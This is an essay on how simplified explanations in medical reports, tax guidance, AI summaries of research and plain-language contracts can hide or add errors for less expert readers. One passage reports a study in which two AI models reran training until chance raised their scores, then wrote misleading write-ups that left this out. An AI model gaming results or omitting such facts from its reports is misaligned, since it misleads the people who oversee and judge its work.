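# When simplifying an explanation for a weaker reader costs accuracy or hides errors

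## What can go wrong when a text is simplified for a weaker reader

Simplifying a text means rewriting it so that people who know less about its subject can follow it. Doctors do this for patients, lawyers for people about to sign contracts, tax offices for taxpayers, and AI systems now do it for anyone who asks. These readers often have to decide whether to have the operation, sign, pay, or trust the answer. Because the text may be wrong, they need to judge whether it is correct as well as understand it. Simplification can make a mistake easier for them to catch, but it can also hide the mistake.

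Simplifying a report can make one error easier to notice while adding another that the reader cannot detect. Suppose surgeons removed a patient's right kidney some years ago, and a radiologist reading her new scan mixes up the sides and dictates, "Status post left nephrectomy. No right hydronephrosis." A program rewrites this in everyday English as, "You no longer have a left kidney. Your right kidney is healthy." The patient knows which kidney she lost, so she will probably notice the swapped sides. She might have missed them in the original if she did not know that a nephrectomy is the removal of a kidney. But the radiologist never wrote that the remaining kidney was healthy, only that it had no hydronephrosis, which is swelling caused by urine that cannot drain. A kidney without it may still have a stone or a tumour. The patient cannot learn this from the plain version, so she may well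 ring the clinic about the sides and still believe that her remaining kidney is fine.

In this example, the radiologist's report is the *source*, the full expert text or reasoning to be simplified. The everyday English is the *simplified version*, a rewriting of the source meant to be easier for a given reader. The patient is the *weaker reader*, a person or AI model that knows less, or can do less, than whoever wrote the source. "Weaker" is relative to the subject of the text, since this patient knows better than the radiologist which kidney she still has.

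### Source errors and introduced errors

The swapped sides are a *source error*, a mistake that was in the text before it was simplified. "Healthy" is an *introduced error*, a mistake made in simplifying, whether by omission, change or addition. The same rewrite of the kidney report exposed a source error and created an introduced one, so it would be only half right to say that it made errors easier to find or that it made them harder to find.

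Readers catch mistakes mainly by comparing a text with what they already know or with another text. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, surveyed patients of three US health systems that let people read their doctors' visit notes, and found that patients do both. One patient saw the wrong eye named for upcoming surgery. A pianist who had gone to the doctor about a painful hand read that there was no pain in it. Others compared documents. A patient whose pathology summary listed two lymph nodes with cancer found three in the detailed report, which changes the stage of the disease and the treatment options. The physician had read only the summary. Another patient, counselled to end a pregnancy because the sac measured 25 mm without visible signs of an embryo, found that the ultrasound report gave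 the measurement as 2.5 mm.

Comparing a simplified text with its source reveals errors that the simplification introduced, but it misses source errors that the simplified version repeats, because the two texts agree. Finding those errors requires knowledge from outside both texts, which is why patients' knowledge of their own bodies and histories matters so much in these surveys. In *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 79 of 445 patients reported noticing errors in their records, many of them in personal details, appointments, medical history and medications, all things patients can check without an expert.

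The surveys don't measure how well patients spot mistakes in their notes. Bell and colleagues report that 4,830 of 22,889 note readers, or 21%, perceived a mistake, but nobody counted the mistakes that were actually in the notes, and some of the perceived ones may be disagreements with the doctor. In *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, 26 of 210 patients found errors, but privacy rules kept the researchers from learning how many there were to find. Less educated patients do seem to miss more mistakes. In Bell and colleagues' survey, 12% of people with a high school education or less reported a mistake, against 26% of those with a master's or doctoral degree. In a separate analysis of serious mistakes that adjusted for age, health and the number of notes read, the least educated group was still 43% less likely to report one than people with a four-year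 degree. More accurate notes are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Research on automatic simplification deals mainly with errors that the simplification introduces. In *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025) classified these errors and had ten annotators label sentences that AI systems had simplified from scientific abstracts. Across 2,659 annotations, the most common fault was the loss of important content (20%). Among the other faults that affect accuracy, the most common were contradiction of the source (14%) and overgeneralization (12%), which means replacing a concept with a broader one that makes the sentence false. Replacing "not swollen with urine" with "healthy" is an overgeneralization. The systems date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. Error rates look lower in medicine, where *Large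 language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives a pooled estimate that 7.2% of AI-simplified scan reports contained an error of some kind. The difficulty of agreeing on faults may be a more lasting finding. When five annotators in the Vendeville study labelled the same sentences, their agreement on errors of information and simplification ranged from close to chance to fair, even though they had the source in front of them and had been told to look for errors.

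Vendeville and colleagues also assume that the source is entirely truthful. That is a sensible way to isolate what the simplifier did, but it leaves out errors in the source. If a rewriter who knew the kidney patient corrected the sides, this scheme would count the correction as an error because it contradicts the source.

Errors in the source text are not rare, especially when a machine wrote the source too. In *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, a radiologist audited 100 chest X-ray reports written by a vision-language model, a system that takes in images as well as text. The failures that could affect a patient's care included findings on the wrong side and reversals of certainty or negation. A simplifier that works from the text alone would repeat these mistakes in clearer words. Because one radiologist did the whole audit, it identifies types of failure but doesn't give reliable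 frequencies.

### Four results that people run together

When someone claims that a simplified version "works", they may mean any of four things.

*Comprehension* is how well a reader can answer questions about what a text says, whether or not the text is right. The kidney patient who answers "healthy" when asked about her right kidney has comprehended the simplified version. *Error detection* is how often a reader rejects wrong statements, measured together with how often the same reader accepts correct ones, because someone who rejects everything would otherwise seem good at detecting errors. *Calibration* is how closely readers' confidence matches how often they are right. The *decision* is what the reader does after reading.

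These can move in opposite directions. Suppose a reader gets ten statements about a drug, five true and five false, in either the manufacturer's dense wording or a plain rewrite. The numbers below are made up to show the arithmetic.

| | Dense version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the text answered correctly, out of 10 | 5 | 9 |
| True statements accepted, out of 5 | 3 | 5 |
| False statements accepted, out of 5 | 2 | 4 |
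| Statements judged correctly, out of 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Average confidence in those judgments | 60% | 90% |

The plain version nearly doubles comprehension but leaves the number of correct judgments unchanged, because its reader is more willing to accept any statement, true or false. The reader rejects two fewer true statements, but *false acceptances*, in which a wrong statement is judged right, rise from two to four. Calibration is also much worse. The reader of the dense version was 60% sure and right 60% of the time, while the reader of the plain version is 90% sure and still right only 60% of the time. The plain version leads to worse decisions if believing a false statement about a dose is more harmful than ignoring a true one, and to better decisions if ignoring the true one is more harmful.

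Published evaluations often measure none of the four. In 14 of the 38 studies that Alabed and colleagues reviewed, lay readers rated how understandable they found scan reports. The average rating rose from 2.16 out of 5 for the originals to 4.04 for the AI-simplified versions, but the reviewers warn that perceived understanding does not always match actual understanding. Confidence does not track accuracy either. *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT* found that 26% of patients were confident that they understood the original reports and 98% that they understood the summaries. Radiologists judged that 83% of the summaries represented the findings "extremely" or "very" well. The other 17% were not necessarily wrong, and the patients and radiologists were answering different questions. Still, when nearly all patients are confident,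 their confidence cannot be used to identify which summaries fell short. Patients are nearly as confident about checking their doctors' notes. In the survey by Bell and colleagues, 80.5% were confident or very confident that they could find mistakes, but no one knows how many of them actually could.

### Plain language and readability scores

The professional practice of writing for such readers is called plain language. ISO's *Plain language* (2023), the international standard, defines it as writing in which the intended readers can easily find what they need, understand it and use it. Writers first work out who the readers are, why they are reading and in what state of mind. They then choose the content, arrange it under helpful headings, prefer familiar words and concise sentences, and keep evaluating the document with readers. Under the standard's ethical clause, writers should also select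 accurate content, include nothing misleading, and not hide or leave out what readers need to know.

All of this makes the author responsible for accuracy. ISO defines evaluation in terms of how well readers find, understand and use information, not whether they would notice if it were false. An author who trusts a faulty source can follow every guideline and still produce a clear, well-organised, usable document that names the wrong kidney.

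ISO sets plain language apart from "mechanical measures such as readability formulas", but those measures are cheap and very common. A *readability score* is a number computed from features such as sentence and word length, used to estimate how hard a text is. The best-known one comes from the US Navy. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation Of New Readability Formulas*, tested 531 enlisted personnel on 18 passages from training manuals. They deleted every fifth word and asked the sailors to fill in the blanks. A passage got the school grade at which half of the readers could restore at least 35% of the missing words. The researchers then looked for the weighted combination of sentence length and word length that best predicted those grades, and arrived at what people now call the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

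grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The sentence "The cancer has spread to the liver" has 7 words and 9 syllables, so its grade is 2.73 + 15.17 − 15.59 = 2.31. "The cancer has not spread to the liver" means the opposite, but its 8 words and 10 syllables give it almost the same grade, 3.12 + 14.75 − 15.59 = 2.28. The longer sentence scores as slightly easier because the extra short word lowers the average word length. Replacing "not" with "now" would not change the score on this formula or the other two in the Navy report, because all three depend only on the lengths of words and sentences.

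The formula is meant for whole passages, where the problem is worse than in a single sentence. In a passage of 170 words, about the average length in the Navy study, one added "not" would typically change the grade level by less than 0.01.

Readability scores are only a rough guide, even to difficulty. Kincaid and colleagues put the accuracy of readability formulas at about one grade level, which seems optimistic given their own results. A passage on rope construction scored grade 16.1 in the sailors' tests but 11.8 by the formula, and one on when to salute scored 5.8 in the tests but 9.3 by the formula. The scores are also easy to manipulate. Cutting every 20-word sentence in half lowers a text's score by 3.9 grades without making any word more familiar. Even a formula that predicted comprehension perfectly wouldn't measure whether readers can detect errors, because the sailors were tested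 on restoring the manual's words, whether or not the manual was correct.

### Judging work that the reader could not have produced

People who use AI systems, and the smaller models that developers sometimes use to check larger ones, increasingly have to judge work beyond their own ability, so they depend on the explanation that comes with it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes what can happen. The research group Epoch AI gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a new method of post-training, the stage that improves a model after its initial training. It compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's achieved none.

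The models' write-ups would have given a reader too good an impression of their methods. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. In its working record, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model being trained), but in its write-up it mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measurements. Sol left them out of its write-up. Both models explained their mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. The write-ups "weren't directly untrue", in Owen and Bye's judgment, but they were misleading because they left out the facts that made the methods unimpressive.

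This case resembles the pathology summary with two lymph nodes. The working records and results are the source, the write-up is the shorter text that a busy person reads, and the errors introduced are omissions. Understanding the write-up perfectly would not have protected a reader from them. Epoch's researchers found the problem because they could read the transcripts, knew how training runs behave and had a human result for comparison. They concluded that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully. Few readers have the time or skill to do that.

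Asking another AI model to check for errors does not necessarily help, since that model may be a weaker reader too. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026) tested the two models on radiology reports and found that they missed such errors, though both are far behind the models of late 2026.

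## Deciding what the simplified version must keep

Every simplified version leaves something out. This does harm when readers would have acted differently had they known the missing fact. So before rewriting, the writer lists the decisions readers will use the text to make and the facts that would change each one. The simplified version must keep those facts and can leave out the rest, even facts that look important to an expert.

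Suppose a shop has a two-page refund policy. Customers use it to decide whether to buy something, and later whether to return it and by when. The 30-day limit affects those decisions, as does an exception for clearance items, which the shop will exchange but not refund. The paragraph about which department handles the paperwork doesn't affect them. A manager then cuts the policy to one line: "You can return any item within 30 days for a full refund." Of the next 100 customers who want their money back, 12 bought their item in the clearance sale, so the shop will offer them only an exchange, despite what the new policy told them.

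The line is right for 88 customers and wrong for 12, but the 12 can't tell that from reading it because it doesn't mention clearance sales. All 100 would get full marks on a comprehension test. A general suspicion that shops make exceptions doesn't help much either. If everyone trusts the line, 12 people make a wasted trip; if no one trusts it, 88 give up a refund they were owed; and if everyone rings to ask, the staff take 100 calls to help 12 customers.

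Adding "Clearance items are different, so ask first" solves most of the problem, because the 12 people with clearance items ring and the other 88 don't. The addition leaves out what the exception provides, but those 12 can see that it applies to them. "Exceptions may apply" would not work, because all 100 readers would still have to guess whether they were affected.

The choice of what to keep depends on how severe the harm could be as well as how many people it could affect. An exception that affects one patient in a thousand belongs in a leaflet if that patient could die.

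### What tends to go missing

Exceptions are one of five kinds of content that are easy to leave out because sentences read better without them. The examples below come from an invented leaflet about a heart drug.

| Easily lost | Source | Shortened version | Decision that could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | Take it daily, unless you are also taking a blood thinner | Take it daily | Whether to take today's tablet |
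| Limit of scope | It lowered blood pressure in adults under 65 over six months | It lowers blood pressure | Whether an 80-year-old should start it |
| Degree of uncertainty | It may prevent strokes, but the only trial was small | It prevents strokes | Whether to give up a proven drug for it |
| Size of a risk | 3 in 1,000 users have serious bleeding | Serious bleeding can occur | Whether the benefit is worth the risk |
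| Disagreement among experts | Cardiologists disagree about its use after a heart attack | Do not use it after a heart attack | Whether to ask for a second opinion |

These losses are harder to catch than the swapped kidneys in the radiology report, which contradicted what the patient remembered. Only a reader who already knows about the trial could notice that "under 65" is missing.

Replacing a number with a word can also hide the size of a risk. Medicine leaflets in the European Union use a fixed scale, on which a "common" side effect is one that affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 users, and a "rare" one affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Readers who don't know the scale have to rely on the everyday meaning. Suppose a drug gives 2 in 100 users a headache, and a patient takes "common" to mean about 30 in 100. She has overestimated the risk fifteenfold and may refuse a drug she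 would otherwise have accepted, although the leaflet is correct by its own definitions. Even readers who know the scale can miss a difference between two drugs, because headaches can be "common" with both when one drug is several times as likely to cause them. Writing "common (2 in 100 people)" adds four words and avoids both problems.

### Contested tax law stated as a simple rule

Official tax guidance in the United States loses several of these things at once. In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2017) examined the publications in which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) explains tax law to the public. They use "simplexity" to mean that the government explains complex law in clear and simple terms without pointing out the complexity or removing it, which would require changing the law itself.

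Blank and Osofsky found that some IRS publications present contested law as a clear rule. Others add the agency's own interpretation to what the law provides (administrative gloss), and others explain the law incompletely, for instance by leaving out exceptions. Cauble (2019) points out that if people complain that guidance is too complex, the IRS might shorten it by dropping details, caveats and exceptions.

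Osofsky (2016), in *Smart Takes*, illustrates the problem with a pizza shop owner who pays $6,000 to repair plumbing after a flood, when her usual plumbing bill is about $3,000 a year. She wants to deduct the cost from her income but has heard that she can't deduct "improvements". The Treasury regulation on the subject is so full of cross-references that a lay reader would get little from it. The IRS publication describes improvements as "generally major expenditures" and lists new plumbing as an example. Since her bill was twice the usual amount, she concludes that she can't deduct it. But the regulations contain no "major expenditure" test, and some of their examples suggest that she could. The plain version helped her decide, but her decision may be wrong, and she has no reason to doubt it.

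Checking a second source may not help a taxpayer, because that source may repeat the IRS's simplification. Osofsky reports that widely used tax software, secondary sources and training materials for tax professionals have adopted the IRS's simplifications. Cauble (2026), drawing partly on the websites of leading companies, likewise finds that third parties often pass on informal IRS guidance.

### Automated guidance

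In 2017 Blank and Osofsky expected simplexity to spread to interactive tax filing. They later studied automated guidance across the federal government for the Administrative Conference of the United States, an agency that advises on administrative procedure. Their *Automated Agencies* (2023) looks most closely at two tools. The IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant takes users through a fixed series of questions and then displays an answer. Emma, the chatbot of US Citizenship and Immigration Services, matches a typed question to a topic and returns text about it.

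In one of their cases, a car salesman asks whether he can deduct the cost of a business degree. The tax assistant asks him several questions, including whether he needs the degree to meet the minimum educational requirements of his trade. He answers no, and it eventually tells him that the cost is deductible. But the law is unsettled. The IRS has often challenged such deductions, and courts rejected them in cases from 1983 and 1988 but allowed them in cases from 1977 and 2005. The outcome can depend on why he wants the degree, which the tool doesn't ask. The tool also says without qualification that artificial teeth are deductible, although Blank and Osofsky read the statute as requiring that the teeth correct a deformity caused by a birth defect, an injury or a disfiguring disease.

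Sometimes the missing fact would have helped the reader. The parents of a college swimmer ask a tool whether her scholarship is taxable. They tell it that all of the money is payment for services because she has to compete and attend fundraising events, and it answers that the scholarship is taxable. Under a 1977 IRS ruling, an athletic scholarship is not taxable if the university can't cancel it when the student is unable to take part. The tool never checks that condition, so the parents may report income they could have left out.

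The Emma example shows why the list of decisions has to come before the list of facts. A permanent resident with a sick relative abroad asks whether permanent residents can leave the country for eight months. Emma replies that an absence of less than a year usually does not affect permanent resident status. This is accurate, but an absence of between six months and a year can break the continuous residence she needs to become a citizen, unless she can persuade the immigration service otherwise. The warning about this is several clicks away on the agency's website, behind a link she has no particular reason to open. Emma's answer covers whether she can keep her green card, but not whether the trip is worth a delay in becoming a citizen, which she also has to decide. An immigration lawyer would probably have raised that question without being asked.

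These problems came from answers that agency staff had written and approved, not from the software. The approval process made staff very confident in the answers. One official told Blank and Osofsky, who conducted ten interviews in 2021, that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", and that the worst the tool could do was match a question to the wrong answer. Agencies judged the tools by counting how often a tool failed to answer and by asking users whether it was easy to use and gave the answer they wanted. In the refund example, all 100 customers could give the one-line policy top marks on such a survey, because the 12 for whom it is wrong don't know that yet.

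Some officials also believed that people did not rely on the tools, which is hard to accept given that the tax assistant received more than five million visits in 2020 and Emma had answered more than 35 million inquiries. However, Blank and Osofsky did not interview users, and they chose their examples to show how the tools go wrong, so the study can't be used to estimate what share of answers mislead. *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky, 2025) extends the account, but the research for it ended in 2023, so it offers little evidence about newer chatbots that compose their own answers. These chatbots could leave out an exception even when every document they draw on includes it.

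### Who gains and who loses

The consequences of a mistake depend on whether the taxpayer pays too little or too much. If the salesman deducts his degree and the IRS audits him, the agency is not bound by what its tool told him. He may owe a penalty as well as the tax, because the tool is not an authority he can cite to show a reasonable basis for the deduction. Cauble (2025) notes in *Exceptional Cases* that people misled by informal guidance have little legal recourse. If the swimmer's parents pay tax that she did not owe, probably nothing happens. The government rarely tells people that they have claimed too little, so the error can stay hidden for good.

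*The Inequity of Informal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky, 2022) describes how the IRS handled pandemic relief payments that the government sent in 2020 to some people who had died. The IRS posted a list of questions and answers on its website telling families to return the money. A former National Taxpayer Advocate, who had represented taxpayers within the IRS, disputed this reading of the statute and pointed out that the IRS had taken the opposite position on the same wording in 2008. IRS managers had also thought at first that the law did not forbid the payments. The posted answer mentioned none of this. Within six months, people had returned nearly 60,000 payments worth more than $72 million. The web page may not have been the only reason, since the Treasury secretary was publicly demanding the money back at the time.

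Simplified tax guidance is much less likely to harm people who can afford tax lawyers. Their lawyers read the statute and the court decisions, notice where the law is unsettled, and argue for the reading that favours their clients. Clients who lose can often still avoid a penalty. Prisoners won a similar dispute over relief payments, but they had enough in common to bring a class action, and a law firm and a public interest group represented them for free. Most people misinformed by a web page have neither advantage. The government gains revenue when taxpayers follow a simplification that favours it, while well-advised taxpayers keep options that the plain version hides from everyone else.

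There is still a good case for such guidance. In 2021 the IRS answered only 11% of calls to its customer service staff, and its printed guides can run to hundreds of pages. A taxpayer who can't get through on the phone will guess or ask a neighbour rather than read the regulations. The tax assistant usually takes 15 minutes or less, and it answers simple questions correctly. For example, it tells a couple with an income of $30,000 that they had to file a return for 2020, because the threshold was $24,800. It also gives everyone the same answer, which telephone staff working from printed guides did not always do. Taxpayers can see from it how the IRS reads the law, so they can avoid a dispute or prepare for one. In *The Uses and Abuses of Simplexity*, a reply to the original article, Zelenak (2017) agrees with that article's main conclusions, including that some simplexity is inevitable when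 an agency has to explain immensely complex law to the general public.

The writer must then decide how much of the hidden complexity a reader needs to see. Blank and Osofsky proposed in 2017 that the IRS "red-flag" its own simplifications and that an outside body review the flags, such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2023 they recommended that agencies tell users when the law is unsettled or contradicts the guidance. Whether such flags work depends on how specific they are. The tax assistant already displays a notice that its answers are not "written advice", but this is as vague as "exceptions may apply". A flag that said "Courts have disagreed about business degrees" would alert the salesman, and everyone else could ignore it.

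Their other main recommendation leaves the plain text as it is. Agencies would let people who had reasonably relied on an automated answer cite that reliance as a defence against penalties. This would protect the salesman from a fine but wouldn't help the swimmer, who needs to learn that the exception exists.

### AI summaries that widen the claims of research

AI-written summaries can lose limits on a finding's scope without anyone deciding to drop them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote from 200 abstracts in leading medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles. Two coders marked whether each text drew a "generalized" conclusion. A text did so if it described a whole category without saying how many of its members the finding covered ("parental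 warmth is protective"), reported a result in the present tense as if it held beyond the people studied, or recommended an action. A third coder, who didn't know where the texts came from, checked 100 of them and mostly agreed.

One trial in the sample tested the diabetes drug dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes. The researchers concluded that either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. The model LLaMA 3.3 70B rewrote this to say that the drug is "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. Its version omits the doses, the 26 weeks, the placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index, and adds the claim that the drug is safe. A parent deciding about long-term treatment would want to know at least that the evidence covers only half a year.

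Overall, summaries had twice the odds of containing a generalized conclusion as the original abstracts. Models differed widely, and asking for accuracy often made such conclusions more common. The table gives the share of texts with generalized conclusions for the 100 medical abstracts.

| | Simple request for a summary | Request that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | not applicable |
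| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The Claude models' summaries did not differ from the originals by a statistically significant margin. For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries by human experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These contained generalized conclusions about as often as the articles did, while the odds of one were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. The comparison somewhat favors people, because those experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have done worse.

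These figures measure wording, and many changes of wording are harmless. One summary counted as overgeneralized because it said bariatric surgery "is associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers, where the abstract said "was associated". Hardly any patient would decide differently because of that verb. The coding counts this change the same as the one in the dulaglutide summary, so the 89% for LLaMA 3.3 is not the share of summaries that would mislead someone. Like Vendeville and colleagues, Peters and Chin-Yee took the source as their standard, so a summary could pass even if it repeated a claim that was already too broad in the source.

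Most of the newer models in the study overgeneralized more than the older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that human raters may have rewarded confident, widely applicable answers during training, though they did not test this. The newest models in the study date from early 2025 and are much less capable than those of late 2026, so the rates and the trend may not hold now.

The failed request for accuracy is probably the more useful result for anyone writing instructions. "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" doesn't specify which details matter to the reader. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers make models report results in the past tense, which would correct the verbs but not restore a missing dose. A writer who has already listed the reader's decisions can ask for particular facts instead: who took part, how long the study lasted, what the treatment was compared with, how large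 the effect was and what did not improve. The study did not test such instructions, but they at least make omissions easy to spot, since anyone can check whether the summary mentions the 26 weeks.

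## Rewriting legal text without changing its meaning

When the IRS oversimplifies a tax rule on its website, the rule doesn't change, and a taxpayer's lawyer can still look it up. But a redrafted contract or statute replaces the original. If a redrafted lease leaves out an exception, the landlord and tenant who sign it lose that exception, and whichever of them wants it back has to persuade the other or a court. Comprehension tests can't show whether the redraft changed the rule, so someone also has to compare the legal effect of the two texts.

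### One clause, changed a step at a time

Contracts are hard to read partly because drafters put clauses inside other clauses, choose rare words and use the passive voice. This invented lease clause has all three features:

> In the event that any sum payable by the Lessee (all such sums, other than the water charges described in Schedule 2, being hereinafter referred to as "the Rent") remains unpaid for fourteen days, the Deposit shall be forfeited.

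The definition in brackets interrupts the sentence for 19 words, and readers have to remember the subject until they reach the verb. The redrafter can move the definition into a sentence of its own:

> In the event that any sum payable by the Lessee remains unpaid for fourteen days, the Deposit shall be forfeited. All sums payable by the Lessee, other than the water charges described in Schedule 2, are hereinafter referred to as "the Rent".

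The legal effect is the same, but a possible mistake is now easier to see. The tenant can lose the deposit over any unpaid sum, including a water bill, even though the drafter kept water charges out of "the Rent". Perhaps the drafter meant to write "if the Rent remains unpaid". In the original, a tenant could easily have thought that the words in brackets protected people who were late with a water bill. Adding "the Rent" would change who loses a deposit, so the redrafter should ask the landlord which version is right rather than add it without asking.

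Next come the rare words:

> If any sum payable by the tenant remains unpaid for fourteen days, the deposit shall be forfeited. All sums payable by the tenant, other than the water charges described in Schedule 2, are called "the Rent".

Replacing "lessee" with "tenant" in a lease is safe only if it is done everywhere. Otherwise, someone may argue that the two words refer to different people. Removing "hereinafter" from the definition of "the Rent" also extends the definition to any earlier clause that mentions "the Rent", because the word had limited it to later clauses.

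That leaves the passives. "Shall be forfeited" doesn't say who does what, and the obvious active version, "the landlord may keep the deposit", gives the landlord a choice that the original did not. "The tenant loses the deposit" keeps the automatic effect:

> If any sum payable by the tenant remains unpaid for fourteen days, the tenant loses the deposit. "The Rent" means all sums payable by the tenant, other than the water charges described in Schedule 2.

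A lease clause that applies when a bill "remains unpaid" should keep that wording. Read literally, the more direct "if the tenant does not pay" would penalize a tenant whose parents had paid the bill on time.

### How much readers gain

Changing the passive took the most care and probably helps readers least. *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) compared contracts with other kinds of writing and found that nested clauses, rare words, passives and unusual capitals were far more common in contracts. In two experiments, 184 people who were not lawyers read contract excerpts with and without these features, and they remembered and understood less of the excerpts in legalese. Nested clauses caused the most difficulty. Replacing words such as "lessee" also helped, but passives and capitals did not make the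 text harder to understand, according to *Objection: No one can understand what you're saying* (MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, 2022). An earlier version of the research, *What did I sign?*, found no evidence that legalese hindered inexperienced readers more than experienced ones.

The same researchers then tested 105 US lawyers in *Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese* (2023), using twelve pairs of contract excerpts, according to Big Think. MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* gives the share of the content each group could recall.

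| | Legalese | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlawyers (2022) | 38% | 45–50% |
| Lawyers (2023) | 45% | just over 50% |

Nonlawyers who read the plain version remembered about as much as lawyers who read the legalese. Plain wording improved recall modestly, and even lawyers who read it forgot nearly half of the text. People who sign contracts can reread them, so low recall matters less than misunderstanding.

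More than 100 other lawyers rated the excerpts. They judged the plain versions better written, more likely to win a client's agreement and just as enforceable.

Ken Adams, who wrote a manual on contract drafting, criticized the design in *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* (2023). He thinks the legalese was too extreme. One passage contained "scienter" and "inter se". In 60 days of contracts filed with the US securities regulator, Adams found "scienter" in only 13 and "inter se" in only 21, compared with 3,742 for "negligence". Lawyers may have given low ratings to prose that hardly any of them would write.

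This objection is a reason to doubt the size of the effect, especially in the ratings, more than its direction. In the 2022 study, nesting hurt recall more than rare words did, and ordinary contracts are full of nested clauses. Kimble's *Answering the Critics of Plain Language* (1994–95) also found gains with a contract in actual use. Kimble rewrote a Michigan state agency's contract for independent contractors, checked the result with the agency's director, and randomly gave each reader one of the two versions. Kimble also tested a South African statute and its redraft. The table shows the share of multiple-choice questions that readers answered correctly.

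| Document and readers | Original | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, 27 agency staff | 53.6% | 78% |
| Contract, 38 law students | 65.6% | 81% |
| Statute, 43 law students | 59.9% | 70% |
| Statute, 24 law-school staff | 55.6% | 67.5% |

Kimble campaigns for plain language and wrote the new contract, so someone else's redraft might do less well. The students also got 30% of the answers on the plain statute wrong, even though they rated its difficulty at 3.7 out of 10, compared with 6.3 for the original.

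Adams makes a stronger case about enforceability. He argues that if two excerpts mean the same thing, they are equally enforceable, so asking lawyers whether they are is like asking whether the earth is flat. The ratings do suggest that lawyers don't, on average, believe legalese adds legal force. But they aren't evidence that the redrafts kept their meaning, because each lawyer saw only one version of a passage and couldn't have noticed a difference between the two.

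Adams adds that, judging by the sample passage, the researchers seem to have avoided phrases that lawyers dispute, such as "time of the essence" and "indemnify and hold harmless". Many lawyers would be reluctant to give these up because they believe the exact words have legal consequences. Adams accepts that the experiment could not have included them, since the two versions would then arguably have meant different things. But as a result, the study mainly covers the wording that is safest to change. Martínez told Adams that a lot of the critique looked "pretty reasonable", and the team decided not to comment further.

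Plain wording also leaves much of a legal text misunderstood. Masson and Waldron (1994) redrafted contracts in stages and tested each version on non-experts. They replaced archaic words such as "indenture", then simplified the sentences and called the parties "I" and "you", and finally replaced or explained the legal terms. By Kimble's account, scores rose from 15% to 36% on one test and from 50.5% to 66% on another. Masson and Waldron concluded that some people would also need basic legal education or a lawyer's advice.

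The lease clause "The tenant loses the deposit" is easy to understand, but in many places the law limits what a landlord may keep, and the lease doesn't mention this. A tenant who understands the sentence may give up money that a court would have returned. Sullivan (2001) makes a similar point about statutes in *The Promise of Plain Language Drafting*. Members of the public must find the right provisions and work out how they apply to their own situation, and shorter sentences don't do this for them. Sullivan therefore expects legislation to remain hard for most people to use even when it is drafted plainly.

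Some evidence suggests that redrafting improves what people do as well as their test scores. Kimble reports that in a study of a plain-language divorce application, the share of applications rejected for errors fell from 42% to 8%. Redrafts can also fail. In a study of four legal documents, plain-language techniques roughly halved readers' errors on three, but errors on the fourth, an insurance policy, went up until the revisers reworked it and added examples.

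### The dispute over precision

Many critics of plain drafting worry mainly about how judges will interpret it. Lawyers often keep an ugly phrase because a court has already decided what it means. If you change it, the law professor Jeremy Telman told Scientific American for *Even Lawyers Don't Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*, "you're kind of rolling the dice" on whether a court will understand the new words as you intended. Martínez replied that truly bulletproof language might never have been challenged in the first place. This is a weak answer because lawyers know what even an unclear phrase means once a court has ruled on it, and a new paraphrase has no ruling behind it.

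Kimble's better reply is that terms of art, the words with a special legal meaning, are rare. In one study, they made up less than 3% of the words. The rest of the document can be simplified, and the critics' examples of technical definitions don't show otherwise. Still, a word count can understate how much these terms matter. "Forfeited" is one of the 39 words in the original lease clause, also under 3%, and the tenant's deposit depends on it.

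The subject matter also doesn't seem to force drafters to nest clauses. In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) asked 80 members of the public to write about crimes and their punishments, sometimes as lawmakers drafting a law and sometimes as tour guides describing one to visitors. People nested more clauses when they wrote as lawmakers, although the two tasks covered comparable content. The researchers think people nest clauses to make a text sound official. They also conclude that laws can be simplified without loss, which goes a little further than the experiment, because a tour guide's description doesn't have to withstand a defence lawyer's arguments in court.

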